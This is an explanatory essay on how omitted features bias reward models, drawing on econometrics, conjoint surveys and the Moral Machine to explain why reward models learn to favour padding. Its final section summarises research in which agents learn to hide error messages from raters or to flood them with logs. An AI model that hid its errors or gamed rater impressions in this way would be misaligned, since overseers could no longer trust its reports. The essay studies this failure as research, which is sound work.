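fitted weight = true weight + omitted weight × slope of the omitted feature on the included one

Economists call the regression that includes every relevant variable "long" and the one they can run "short". *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) defines omitted-variable bias as the difference between a feature's weights in the two regressions.

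Suppose the raters value each point of accuracy at +2 and each extra hundred words at −0.5, and accuracy rises by 0.6 points per hundred words. If the reward model includes length but omits accuracy, its fitted weight on length is −0.5 + 2 × 0.6 = +0.7, so it rewards longer answers even though the raters prefer shorter ones when accuracy is equal.

A weight of +0.7 is the best available for forecasting. Longer answers do win more often in these data, so a test on further pairs from the same source wouldn't reveal a problem. The weight becomes a problem when training makes answers longer without making them more accurate, for example by restating the question and adding caveats. Padding an answer by 300 words raises the model's reward by 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 and lowers the true reward by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The gap of 3.6 is the value of the 1.8 points of accuracy that usually come with 300 extra words.

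The slope δ depends on which answers the raters happened to see. If accuracy rose by only 0.25 points per hundred words, the fitted weight would be zero and length would seem not to matter. If the answers came from a chatbot that already padded heavily, the slope might be 0.1 and the weight −0.3, which has the right sign but is too small. The raters have the same values in all three cases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points to several preference datasets in which annotators tend to choose the longer answer, but this pattern alone can't show whether they like length or something that comes with it. (Raters who can't check the facts may also guess at accuracy from length, which would have a similar effect.)

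When a model has several features, the value of an omitted one is split among all those that help predict it. Suppose the model also counts citations, which the raters don't care about, and the best prediction of accuracy is now 0.2 points per hundred words plus 0.5 points per citation. The weight on length becomes −0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = −0.1, which is closer to the true value of −0.5. But citations get a weight of 0 + 2 × 0.5 = +1, so training will favour answers with more citations, whether or not they support anything. A robot can make the same kind of mistake if people keep their distance from someone sitting beside a laptop and it concludes that they are avoiding the laptop.

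Including a noisy measure of the missing feature solves only part of the problem. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a user's engagement raises both the quality and the length of an answer, but preferences depend only on quality. A reward model given length and a noisy measure of quality still assigns weight to length, so padding an answer can raise its reward.

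In the accuracy example, suppose an automated fact-checker measures accuracy with an error that has the same variance as v. The best prediction of true accuracy is then half the checker's result plus 0.3 points per hundred words. The fitted weight on length falls from +0.7 to −0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = +0.1, so the model still rewards padding.

In the simulation, the remedy is to subtract the part that length predicts from both the quality measure and the preference, then fit the reward to what remains. The resulting reward gives length zero weight, which is correct there because nobody in the simulation cares about length. For raters who dislike long answers, a weight of zero would still be wrong, though less wrong than +0.7.

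### Why choice data also shrink the weights

The derivation so far assumed that the analyst can measure reward directly. Reward models usually learn from choices, where the remainder w_A·v has a second effect. No feature in the model accounts for it, so it adds to the random error and shrinks all the fitted weights together. The standard logit error has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. Mood (2009), in *Logistic Regression*, gives an approximate formula that combines both effects. In the notation of the example, it is

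fitted weight ≈ (w_L + w_A·δ) × √(3.29 / (3.29 + w_A²·Var(v)))

If v has a variance of 1, the square root is √(3.29/7.29), or 0.67, and the weight on length is about 0.47 instead of 0.7. Padding by 300 words then adds 1.4 to the model's reward, but the true loss is still 1.5.

The formula slightly understates the shrinkage because it accounts for the remainder's effect on the spread of the error distribution but not on its shape. Mood simulated 1,000 datasets with an omitted weight of 2 and a variance of 1, and the estimates averaged 0.61 times the true weight. That factor would reduce the weight on length to about 0.43.

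In a logit, unlike in ordinary linear regression, omitting a feature biases the weights on the included features even if it is uncorrelated with them. Mood illustrates this with artificial data on who goes to university, in which girls and boys have the same distribution of IQ scores but girls are much more likely to go. The weight on IQ is 0.99 with sex in the model and 0.80 without it.

Leaving sex out of a logit model shrinks the weight on IQ because averaging two S-shaped curves gives a flatter one. At an average IQ, girls have a 73% chance of going to university and boys 27%, which averages to 50%. One unit higher on the IQ scale, the chances are 88% and 50%, which averages to 69%. The rise from 50% to 69% corresponds to a logit weight of only 0.80, compared with 0.99 for girls and for boys separately.

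This shrinkage reduces every weight by the same factor, so it preserves their ratios. *Robustness of Logit Analysis* (Cramer, 2006) shows that it also has little effect on how much a feature changes the choice probabilities on average. Cramer simulated 100 samples of 3,000 choices that depended equally on two uncorrelated features. Omitting one feature reduced the other's average weight from 1.00 to 0.66. But the average change in choice probability per unit of the remaining feature was 0.129 whether or not the other feature was included, although omitting it moved the predicted probabilities closer to 50%.

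Shrinkage alone harms a reward model much less than misattribution does. The ranking of answers stays the same, and a developer can offset the smaller rewards by weakening the penalty for drifting from the original model. The reward still gives no credit for the omitted feature, so training can let that feature deteriorate.

The two effects can also cancel out in a single weight. Suppose the true weight on some feature is 1, the weight on the omitted feature is 2, the slope is 0.25 and v again has a variance of 1. Misattribution raises the first weight to 1.5 and shrinkage brings it back to 1.0. The omission also shrinks the weights on unrelated features by a third, so this feature counts for 50% too much relative to them. An analyst who later adds the missing feature will see no change in this weight and may conclude that the omission was harmless. Comparing the ratios between weights in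 each model would reveal the error. Mood warns against comparing logit weights themselves across models for this reason.

### House prices with missing neighbourhood data

Hedonic regression avoids the shrinkage because analysts observe prices rather than choices. But it omits many features, and economists have studied whether a more flexible model makes those omissions more or less harmful.

The simplest price function is linear. A semi-log function uses the logarithm of price, and a log-log function also takes logarithms of the features. A Box–Cox function applies a power transformation estimated from the data, with linear and logarithmic forms as special cases. The quadratic versions add squares and products of the features.

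Cropper, Deck and McConnell (1988), in *On the Choice of Functional Form for Hedonic Price Functions*, compared six such functions on simulated housing markets in which they knew what buyers would pay for each characteristic. Kuminoff and colleagues recount that the quadratic Box–Cox function did best when it included everything buyers cared about, but the simpler functions did best when a characteristic was missing or replaced by a proxy. This finding was influential, and 80% of 69 later property-value studies that cited it used a linear, semi-log or log-log function.

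Kuminoff and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They started from about 104,000 house sales in Wake County, North Carolina, and chose distributions of buyers' tastes that roughly reproduced the actual prices. They then drew random samples of homes and households, calculated prices at which every household would be in its preferred home, and fitted hedonic models to the results. They ran 54,000 regressions on 540 models. The table shows the average error in the estimated value of a characteristic, as a percentage of its true value, in markets of 2,000 homes. The three omitted variables were the neighbourhood's median income, its share of residents under 18 and the distance to the nearest shopping centre.

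| Price function | Nothing omitted | Three variables omitted | Three omitted, with census-tract dummies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40% | 81% | 43% |
| Semi-log | 34% | 71% | 38% |
| Log-log | 37% | 78% | 40% |
| Linear Box–Cox | 35% | 76% | 41% |
| Quadratic | 26% | 64% | 28% |
| Quadratic Box–Cox | 13% | 71% | 26% |

Omitting the variables roughly doubled the error of the four simpler functions and multiplied that of the quadratic Box–Cox, the most flexible function, by more than five. Because the quadratic Box–Cox had a much smaller error to begin with, it ended up about as accurate as the simpler functions, whereas the 1988 study would suggest that it should be less accurate. One explanation is sample size, since the earlier study used only 200 homes and a function with many parameters needs more data.

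The last column adds a separate constant for each census tract, a small area the Census Bureau uses for statistics. A sample of 2,000 homes covered about 100 tracts. These constants, called fixed effects, account for anything that raises or lowers the price of every home in a tract equally. The other weights then depend only on comparisons between homes in the same tract, where income and the distance to shops vary much less. Adding the constants removed nearly all the extra error from most of the functions, although the quadratic Box–Cox error was still twice its original 13%.

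When Kuminoff's group chose the three omitted variables at random and kept the tract dummies, the quadratic Box–Cox function had an average error of 31% to 35%, depending on how they modelled buyers' tastes. But the error for whichever characteristic it estimated worst averaged 57% to 74%.

### What cancels in a pairwise comparison

Training a reward model on pairs of answers controls for the prompt, much as a dummy variable for census tract controls for what houses in the same tract share. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so a prompt that makes every answer more pleasant to read raises both rewards equally, and the effect cancels when the rewards are subtracted. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that this works only if the prompt's effect is additive, which they think is rare. For instance, people want a summary to be more concise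 than a short story, so the value of conciseness depends on the prompt and doesn't cancel.

Accuracy doesn't cancel either, because it differs between two answers to the same prompt. Pairing therefore doesn't change the +0.7 in the earlier example. It would help only if both answers in a pair were equally accurate.

Omitting a feature of the rater can also cause misattribution when raters write their own prompts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and like them. A reward model without data on who is an expert may learn to favor jargon for everyone who asks a similar question.

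They tested a related problem on a version of the HH-RLHF data that labels every pair for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Their models received the rater's objective as an input, so no feature was omitted. But in one training set, helpfulness raters judged only ordinary requests for help, and harmlessness raters judged only prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. When the researchers swapped the objectives and prompts, all the models scored just under 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Including a feature is therefore of little use if it never varies separately from another one, and accuracy improved as the researchers added mismatched examples to the training set.

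### What flexible reward models can and can't fix

A neural network given only length can learn the average reward at each length more exactly than a straight line would, but it can't recover accuracy. Suppose the true reward adds 2 for each point of accuracy and subtracts 0.5 for each hundred words, and that accuracy rises by 0.6 points per hundred words up to 500 words and then levels off. A flexible model will learn a slope of +0.7 per hundred words up to 500 words and −0.5 after that. Padding a 100-word answer to 500 words would then raise its score by 2.8 and lower its true reward by 2. Flexibility does help past 500 words, where a straight line with a positive slope would go on rewarding padding.

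Chernozhukov and colleagues prove a general version of the omitted-variable formula that covers flexible models. Leaving out a feature makes the model worse both at predicting the outcome and at separating the independent variation in an included feature from the variation that other things explain. The bias is the average product of these two errors, so it can be zero even when the omitted feature is very important. In one of their examples, an unobserved quantity U adds to the outcome, and the included feature equals U². High values of the feature are equally likely to come from a positive or a negative U, so the effects of U cancel out. Researchers can also use the formula to work out how strong an omitted feature would have to be to overturn a result.

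The house-price results suggest that a flexible reward model's good performance with complete features is weak evidence of how well it will perform when some are missing. With variables missing, the simple price functions were no more accurate than the flexible ones, and with tract dummies the quadratic ones were clearly better, so the results don't show that simple reward models are safer. Bishop and colleagues now recommend nonlinear price functions as standard practice.

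The fivefold increase in error doesn't necessarily carry over to neural networks either. A quadratic Box–Cox function can only transform and multiply the variables it is given. A language-model reward model takes the whole answer as input, so it may learn to recognise accuracy even if nobody supplied it as a feature. In that case, the extra flexibility lets the model use the missing feature instead of fitting the wrong one more closely.

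Whether the model learns such a feature well depends partly on the training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took answers already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They trained reward models on the text without the scores, and varied how strongly the two scores were correlated in the training pairs. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs where the correlation was negative.

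| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

On the ordinary test, accuracy falls by less than two points from the top row to the bottom, so the problem hardly shows. With a negative correlation, test accuracy falls by nearly seven points. The third row is the realistic one, because the two scores have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset. The researchers note that unlimited data could in principle separate the two features, since the correlation was never perfect. More data of the same kind wouldn't help in the accuracy–length example, where the input doesn't include accuracy.

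### Omitted features that change over time

Tract dummies can't control for differences between houses in the same tract. With data on houses that sold twice, analysts can regress the change in price on the change in each feature. A fine view or a badly planned kitchen cancels out of the regression if its value is the same at both sales.

This differencing fails when the omitted features also change between sales. Kuminoff and colleagues simulated the opening of a new ring road that shortened commutes in parts of Wake County, and estimated what buyers would pay for a shorter commute. With nothing omitted, differencing gave an average error of 17% to 34%, depending on the price function. When the regression left out income, the share of under-18s and the distance to shops, the error rose to between 49% and 56%, because income and the share of under-18s had changed between the sales. Using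 a single year's sales with tract dummies gave an error of only 17% to 23%.

In *A Theory-Based Approach to Hedonic Price Regressions with Time-Varying Unobserved Product Attributes*, Bajari, Cooley and colleagues (2010) tried to solve this problem for air pollution in the San Francisco Bay Area. New businesses, for example, can make a neighbourhood both more desirable and more polluted. They reasoned that a house's earlier sale price contains information about whatever the dataset lacks, because the buyers saw the house.

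Let x be pollution at the first sale and ξ the value of all the omitted attributes, so that log price = α + βx + ξ. If a house sold for more than its recorded features would predict, ξ was high. The researchers assume that its value at the second sale is

ξ′ = γξ + η

where γ says how much of the original value persists and η is a change that buyers couldn't have predicted. Replacing ξ with the unexplained part of the first price gives

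log price′ = α′ + βx′ + γ(log price − α − βx) + η

The later pollution level x′ may still be correlated with η, since a new factory could affect both. The researchers therefore replace x′ with a prediction based only on what buyers could have known at the first sale.

They applied this method to about 76,000 pairs of sales between 1990 and 2006. A conventional model with a fixed effect for each house gave the wrong sign for PM10 (particles less than ten micrometres across). It implied that buyers of a median-priced home would pay $139 a year to have one more microgram per cubic metre of air, while the new method implied that they would pay $88 a year to avoid it. The conventional model also gave sulphur dioxide and ozone about half the value that the new method did. The estimated annual payment to avoid one part per billion was $56 rather than $137 for sulphur dioxide, and $91 rather than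 $172 for ozone.

These estimates depend on buyers making no systematic errors in predicting how a neighbourhood will change. Bajari and colleagues checked this assumption with about 16,700 homes that had sold three times. Several features known at the second sale predicted the later return, but the differences they calculated were below 1% of the purchase price a year, which supports the assumption as an approximation. The method also requires that buyers could see the omitted attributes. Similarly, an unexpectedly high rating can reveal a good quality in an answer that the features miss, but only if the rater could notice it.

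### Changing one feature at a time

Many economists now prefer to study cases where the feature of interest changed for reasons unrelated to the omitted ones. Bishop and colleagues, in their review, treat this as the starting point for good practice. One approach compares homes on either side of a school-zone boundary, within perhaps a quarter of a mile of it. These homes share the same shops, parks and air, so a jump in price at the boundary is probably due to the schools. The estimate can still be wrong if richer families choose the side with better schools and spend more on their surroundings. The results also may not apply to homes far from any boundary.

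Another approach compares price changes in places that a new policy affected with price changes elsewhere. This removes the effect of omitted features that stay constant, but it usually assumes that the implicit prices stay constant too. If they change, the correction can introduce an error almost as large as the one it removes. Bishop and colleagues describe a study of school quality by Kuminoff and Pope (2014) covering five American metropolitan areas between 2003 and 2007, when housing boomed and a federal law changed school policy. An ordinary comparison of homes overstated the value of better schools by 94%, while the comparison of changes understated it by 75% because the price function had shifted. One remedy is to let the implicit prices differ between periods.

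Developers of reward models have an advantage over economists here, because rewriting an answer is far easier than moving a house. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to study length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They tested four reward models trained on ordinary pairs of answers, and examined 2,500 of these pairs. Annotators had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used jargon.

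To isolate the features, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature and leave the rest alone. They then had it rewrite each exaggerated answer to undo the change, and compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

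This resembles the accuracy–length example, in which raters dislike a feature that the model rewards. The pattern wasn't uniform, since people also liked lists, and the reward models' scores matched people's preferences most often there. The models read the full text, so they may have learned relevant features such as accuracy but given them too little weight. Whether or not they did, the ordinary training pairs couldn't show how people would react to more jargon or padding when the content stayed the same.

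## How people answer when an attribute is not shown

The omitted-variable formula applies when people react to something the model doesn't record, as house buyers react to crime. But conjoint surveys often leave an attribute out of both the question and the model, and people who rate chatbot answers often can't tell whether a claim is true. They still have to choose, and how they handle the missing information can change the weights on every attribute they can see.

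### Ignoring, guessing and marking down

In the earlier survey of rented flats, the part-worths were 0.6 for a balcony and −0.4 for each extra $100 of rent. The tenant might also value quiet, at 0.5 per point on a scale, but the survey gives no information about street noise. If the tenant never thinks about noise, the survey recovers the first two part-worths correctly, and the balcony is still worth $150 a month.

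Now suppose the tenant assumes that streets are 0.2 points quieter for each extra $100 in rent. This partly offsets the tenant's dislike of high rent, so the fitted part-worth of rent becomes −0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.3, and the balcony seems to be worth $200. Huber and McCann showed in 1982 that consumers use their beliefs about price and quality to infer whichever is missing, according to *Modeling the Effects of Including/Excluding Attributes in Choice Experiments* (Islam, Louviere and Burke, 2007).

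The arithmetic is the same as in the omitted-variable formula, but the slope now describes how the tenant believes the missing attribute varies with the shown one. Researchers can remove a correlation from their data by varying rent independently of the other attributes, but this doesn't change what tenants assume about real streets.

People may also rate an option lower because information about it is missing. Johnson and Levin found in 1985 that evaluations fell as more information went missing, and Simmons and Lynch later suggested that people take the missing information itself as a bad sign. If only one of two flats has a noise rating, people rate the other one lower. If neither has a rating, both are marked down equally and the comparison between them doesn't change, but fewer people would say yes to a question such as "Would you rent this flat?"

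People may also give more weight to the attributes they can see. If all the weights rise in proportion, this looks like a higher scale β and willingness to pay doesn't change. But they may rise unevenly. In *Conjoint Surveys Can Lead to Inflated Values of Minor Product Features*, an interview on the website of the litigation consultancy Analysis Group, the marketing professor David Reibstein reports that leaving out major features can inflate willingness to pay for minor ones by up to 200%.

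Reibstein gives two reasons. The survey draws attention to things buyers would otherwise overlook, and it often makes them choose between products that differ only in minor ways. Most drivers hardly care which side of the car the fuel cap is on. But if nothing else differs, they may pick their preferred side nearly every time, and a logit model treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preference. Reibstein thinks these surveys can still show which of two features matters more, but not how much more in dollars.

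His interview partner, Robert Vigil, describes a lawsuit over faulty iPhone touchscreens. An expert's survey described phones by storage, screen size, talk time, price and the fault, but left out brand, camera and processor. The survey led to damages estimates of $323 to $432, or 52% to 69% of the phone's price, for a fault that appeared in fewer than 6% of phones and didn't make the screen inoperable. Vigil thinks these estimates are almost certainly too high, although the estimates alone don't show how much the missing features contributed.

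According to a 2004 review by Kardes, Posavac and Cronley, which Islam and colleagues draw on, people infer missing information only when they realise it is missing, and they are more likely to notice when they compare options side by side. Sawtooth Software's *Reexamining the No-Choice Option in Conjoint Analysis* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that not knowing what rival products offer and cost changes the part-worths of brands but not those of other features. This is probably because a familiar brand is the best available clue to what the survey leaves out.

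### Learning what to expect

Some surveys show only a few attributes in each question and change them from one question to the next. Respondents can then learn from earlier questions what to expect when an attribute is missing. In *Modeling behavioral regularities of consumer learning in conjoint analysis*, Bradlow, Hu and Ho (2004) extend their model of this learning from the same issue of the *Journal of Marketing Research*. In the original model, respondents guess a missing level from the earlier levels of that attribute and from those of other attributes, especially levels of the other attributes that match the product in front of them.

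For example, suppose a survey shows a tenant a quiet flat with a balcony for $1,000, then a noisy one without a balcony for $1,400. The third flat has a balcony and costs $1,000, but the survey doesn't mention noise. A tenant who averages the earlier noise levels will guess a level in between. A tenant who looks for the most similar flat will guess that the third is quiet, like the first. If the first flat had been noisy, the tenant who looks for a match would have liked the third one less. Answers can therefore depend on the order of the questions as well as on the tenant's values.

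Bradlow and his co-authors tested the model and found that the relative importance of attributes could shift when people judged partial descriptions. Giving people different information about the product category beforehand also changed how they inferred the missing attributes. The researchers suggest that people may construct their part-worths during a survey instead of retrieving them from memory.

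Alba and Cooke (2004), in *When Absence Begets Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, welcomed the attempt but doubted that people always infer missing levels in the same way. They expected the process to vary with how people understand the task, what they already believe about how attributes go together, and whether careful guessing is worth the effort. In response, Bradlow and colleagues added several new rules for filling in missing levels.

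Extra rules make the model more realistic but harder to test, because a choice shows only the combined effect of what a person guesses about the missing attribute and how much they value it. When the noise level isn't shown, a tenant who values quiet at 0.5 a point and expects 0.2 more points of it per extra $100 in rent gives the same answers as one who values it at 1 and expects 0.1. Researchers can separate the guess from the value only if some questions state the noise level. They can then estimate the value of quiet from those questions and work out the guess from the rest.

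### Switching attributes on and off

The most direct way to find out how leaving out an attribute affects people's answers is to run the same survey with and without it. Louviere and Islam did this for delivered pizza and packaged fruit juice in *To Include or Exclude Attributes in Choice Experiments*. They included seven attributes of each product in some versions of the survey and left them out of others. For pizza, these were crust, number of toppings, delivery time, free delivery, garlic bread, chicken wings and salad. Brand, price and the type of juice always appeared.

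Seven switches have 2⁷ = 128 possible settings. The researchers used 32 of them, chosen so that they could estimate the effect of each switch, and of each pair of switches, separately. They ran a separate conjoint experiment for each setting, in which 18 participants saw one product at a time on a website and said whether they would buy it. Covering both products took 64 experiments and 1,152 people.

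Louviere and Islam compared willingness to pay across experiments because it is a ratio of weights, so scale cancels out. For every attribute, some experiments gave estimates far outside the 95% confidence bounds around the average. This is weaker evidence of real differences between experiments than it seems, because bounds around an average of 32 estimates are more than five times narrower than the normal spread of single estimates, so many would fall outside by chance. Each estimate also came from only 18 people and required dividing by an uncertain price weight.

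Their regressions are better evidence, because they relate the estimates to the attributes each experiment included. For pizza, the values of crust and delivery time were especially sensitive to which other attributes were shown, and the weight on price depended on whether people saw the number of toppings and the delivery time. For juice, the differences mainly involved the percentage of real fruit juice, and showing or hiding the packaging type affected many estimates. A trade-off measured in one of these surveys may therefore not hold in another that lists different attributes.

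### Taste or consistency

Islam and colleagues ran a similar experiment, again with 32 settings per product and 18 people in each, but asked whether a missing attribute changes how much people like a product or just how consistently they choose. Their model treats "missing" as one more level of each attribute. That level has a part-worth, which affects the product's utility V, and an effect on the scale β:

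P(buy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βV)), where log β is a sum of effects, one for each attribute

Scale and weights can't be separated in a single survey. Across surveys, the researchers could separate changes in scale from changes in weights by assuming that the part-worths stay the same, so that a proportional change in all their estimates counts as a change in β. The table gives the researchers' estimates, with an asterisk where the effect is statistically significant at the 5% level.

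| Missing attribute | Effect on utility | Effect on log β |
|---|---|---|
| **Pizza** | | |
| Crust | 0.009 | 0.217* |
| Number of toppings | 0.000 | 0.203* |
| Delivery time | 0.007 | 0.210* |
| Free delivery | 0.008 | 0.061* |
| Garlic bread | −0.005 | 0.147* |
| Chicken wings | −0.013 | 0.090* |
| Salad | 0.014 | 0.079* |
| **Juice** | | |
| Fresh or from concentrate | −0.001 | 0.060 |
| Percentage of real juice | −0.097* | 0.393* |
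| Number of packs | 0.071* | 0.202* |
| Added vitamin C | −0.018 | 0.066 |
| Added sugar | 0.054* | 0.157* |
| Added calcium | 0.013 | −0.001 |
| Packaging | 0.071* | 0.261* |

For pizza, leaving out an attribute had no significant effect on utility, but leaving out any of the seven made choices more consistent. Leaving out the crust, for example, multiplied β by e^0.217, or 1.24, relative to the average over all its levels. For juice, leaving out any of four attributes affected utility. People were less likely to buy when they didn't know how much real juice a drink contained, and more likely to buy when they didn't know about sugar, packaging or the number of packs.

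A change in how consistently people answer can easily look like a change in what they like. People said they would buy 58.7% of pizzas when the survey left out delivery time and 55.3% when it included it. This suggests that they liked the pizzas more without that information, but raising the consistency β also increases the chance of a yes when a pizza's value V is above zero. With V = 0.2, multiplying β by 1.23 raises that chance from 55% to 56%, even though V stays the same.

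If leaving out an attribute has no effect on utility, people may have ignored the gap or guessed a typical value. A missing delivery time had a part-worth of 0.007, between those of 20 minutes (0.25) and 30 minutes (−0.08), which corresponds to a delivery time of about 27 minutes. By the same calculation, people treated a juice of unknown content as if it were about 50% real juice. Islam and colleagues suggest that people rely on what they know from shops. If so, whether leaving out an attribute appears to lower or raise utility depends on how the researcher's levels compare with the ones people expect.

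The finding that only consistency changed for pizza also depends on the model. The researchers fitted the same answers with a mixed logit, which lets the weights vary between people but holds β fixed. In that model, leaving out the crust significantly increased purchases and leaving out salad reduced them. The mixed logit fitted the data better than the variable-scale model. In settings not used for fitting, it predicted choices better for juice but worse for pizza.

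In both models, the weight of one attribute relative to another stays the same when a third is not shown. The variable-scale model can only raise or lower all the weights together, so it can't detect the shifts in willingness to pay that Louviere and Islam reported. Its results for pizza therefore don't contradict theirs.

The papers do disagree about whether missing attributes make choices noisier. Louviere and Islam wrote that error was lowest when people saw every attribute, while the 2007 paper found that choices became more consistent when attributes were missing. Either result is plausible, because a shorter description is easier to judge, but someone who notices that an important fact is missing may become less certain. The disagreement could also come from how error was measured. Louviere and Islam gave no detailed analysis of error, but they compared their experiments using R², the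 share of variation that a model explains, which can rise just because the products differ in more ways.

It isn't clear whether the disagreement comes from the data or the analysis. Both papers have the same products, attributes, 32 settings and group size of 18, which suggests a common dataset. But Louviere and Islam describe a website, while the 2007 paper describes a printed questionnaire for marketing students. Neither paper says whether they share data, and the later one doesn't cite the earlier.

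If the 2007 result is right, a high β is weak evidence that a feature list is complete. When the model omits a feature that people can see, their choices look noisier, but hiding the feature from people as well can make their choices look cleaner. Some of this drop in noise may come from hiding disagreement, because the model doesn't separate a person's inconsistency from differences between people. For example, when a menu doesn't mention chicken wings, people's different opinions of them can't affect their choices.

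### The Moral Machine

A fixed list of attributes can also affect a moral conclusion. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions about self-driving cars from people in 233 countries and territories. Users of the study's website saw a car about to crash and chose which of two groups it should spare. The scenarios varied nine factors: species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve.

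The researchers used conjoint analysis to estimate how much each factor changed the probability of being spared, averaged over the other factors. Being young rather than elderly raised that probability by 49 percentage points. Users also strongly favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, and showed weaker preferences for women, fit people and people of high status. A German government commission had proposed in 2017 that cars make no distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad's group warned that policymakers who refused to give children special status would have to explain why and expect a strong backlash when a car sacrificed a child.

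Users of the Moral Machine had no way to ask for a car that ignored age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this mattered in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program cars. Some had to choose which of two groups to save, as in the Moral Machine, while others could also choose to treat the groups equally. On the gender question, 87.7% of those forced to pick a group saved the women, but when equal treatment was on offer, 97.9% preferred it.

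The same preferences can produce both answers. Suppose that people give any rule that uses gender a weight of −5, but also lean slightly towards women, which adds 1 to a rule that saves women and subtracts 1 from a rule that saves men. The rewards are then −4 for saving women, −6 for saving men and 0 for ignoring gender. With β = 1, the logit formula predicts that 88% will save women if those are the only two rules, and that 98% will ignore gender if they can choose any of the three. Two free weights can match almost any two percentages, so this doesn't show that the weights are right. But it does show that a forced choice leaves out the dislike of using gender, because both of its rules use gender, so the −5 cancels and only the slight lean affects the answers. A car trained on those answers would always save women, which nearly everyone rejects.

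In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, accept that users couldn't state a preference for equality, but point out that each scenario varied at least two factors. Users who objected to age discrimination could have decided on other grounds, and if millions had done so, the estimated effect of age would have been close to zero. This argument is weaker for someone who objects to a rule that discriminates by age but sees no harm in using age as a tie-breaker when the car must hit somebody.

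They also criticised the wording of Bigman and Gray's question because only the two unequal options mentioned killing. Bigman and Gray had tried a version in which the car decides "who to save and who to kill" without considering personal features. In that version, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but it remained high for gender (92.6%) and social status (84.7%).

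The reply adds unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The most common setting was equality for gender and fitness, where the original estimates were weak, but not for age, where the estimate was strong. The sliders clearly conflicted with the scenarios only on social status, where users had favoured high-status people in the scenarios but put the slider in the middle. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have pulled the final settings towards those choices, although more than 99% of users moved at least one slider.

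"Treat equally" also doesn't specify what a car should do. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) replaced it with three definite rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the groups. Their 102 participants chose the impartial option 90% of the time for gender and 74% for status, but only 41% for age. Staying on course was more popular than the other two rules. The Moral Machine's options therefore seem to have misrepresented people's views on gender and status much more than on age, where many people do want to save the child.

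### Raters who can't check the answer

Raters who compare two chatbot answers see all the text but often can't tell which one is true. If the raters in the earlier accuracy–length example can't check the facts and assume that accuracy rises by 0.6 points per hundred words, they will choose as if length had a weight of +0.7, even though they dislike length itself.

Changing one feature at a time doesn't solve this problem. If a developer pads an answer without changing its content, raters who know the facts will prefer the shorter version, but those who judge accuracy by length will prefer the padded one. The experiment will again give a weight of +0.7 for this second group. That weight correctly measures how length affects their choices, but part of the effect comes from mistaken guesses about accuracy.

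In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the strongest association with people's ratings of AI answers, although the accompanying survey of their priorities didn't ask about it. Ratings rose by 5.56 points for each standard deviation of length, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings. The association with length was stronger in conversations on controversial topics. People may rely on length when they find the content hard to judge, or they may just want fuller answers on such topics.

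*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a developer trains a model on choices like these. In the paper's model, a rater sees only part of what an AI agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses according to the expected reward under that belief. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it learns how good the behaviour looks to the rater.

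In one example, an agent installs software while the rater reads a log, and the agent can hide error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or failed to install it and hid the error. A trusting rater assumes that the agent skipped it, which is less bad than a failed installation, so the agent learns to hide its errors. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can print a long log that the rater would prefer not to read. A suspicious rater assumes that no message means the agent did nothing, so the agent learns to print the long log every time.

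Lang and colleagues call the first habit deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and prove that at least one of them must occur whenever training on appearances produces a policy that isn't truly optimal and the best policy doesn't look best. (The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.) The reasoning is short. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

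The learned policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value. So the rater either overestimates the learned policy more than the best policy, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is called overjustification.

If the developer knows what raters believe, training can correct for those beliefs. In a test with simulated raters on four versions of the software examples, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected method found it in three, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. Some ambiguity remains even when the developer knows the rater's beliefs perfectly. If a successful installation looks the same with or without hidden errors, the developer can learn only the average value of the two cases from the rater's choices, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. This resembles aliasing,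 except that the model could tell the outcomes apart and the rater can't.

Real raters' beliefs are harder to specify, because they differ between people and nobody has a belief about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features that affect the reward. They prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward, provided that knowing the beliefs exactly would leave no ambiguity about the reward.

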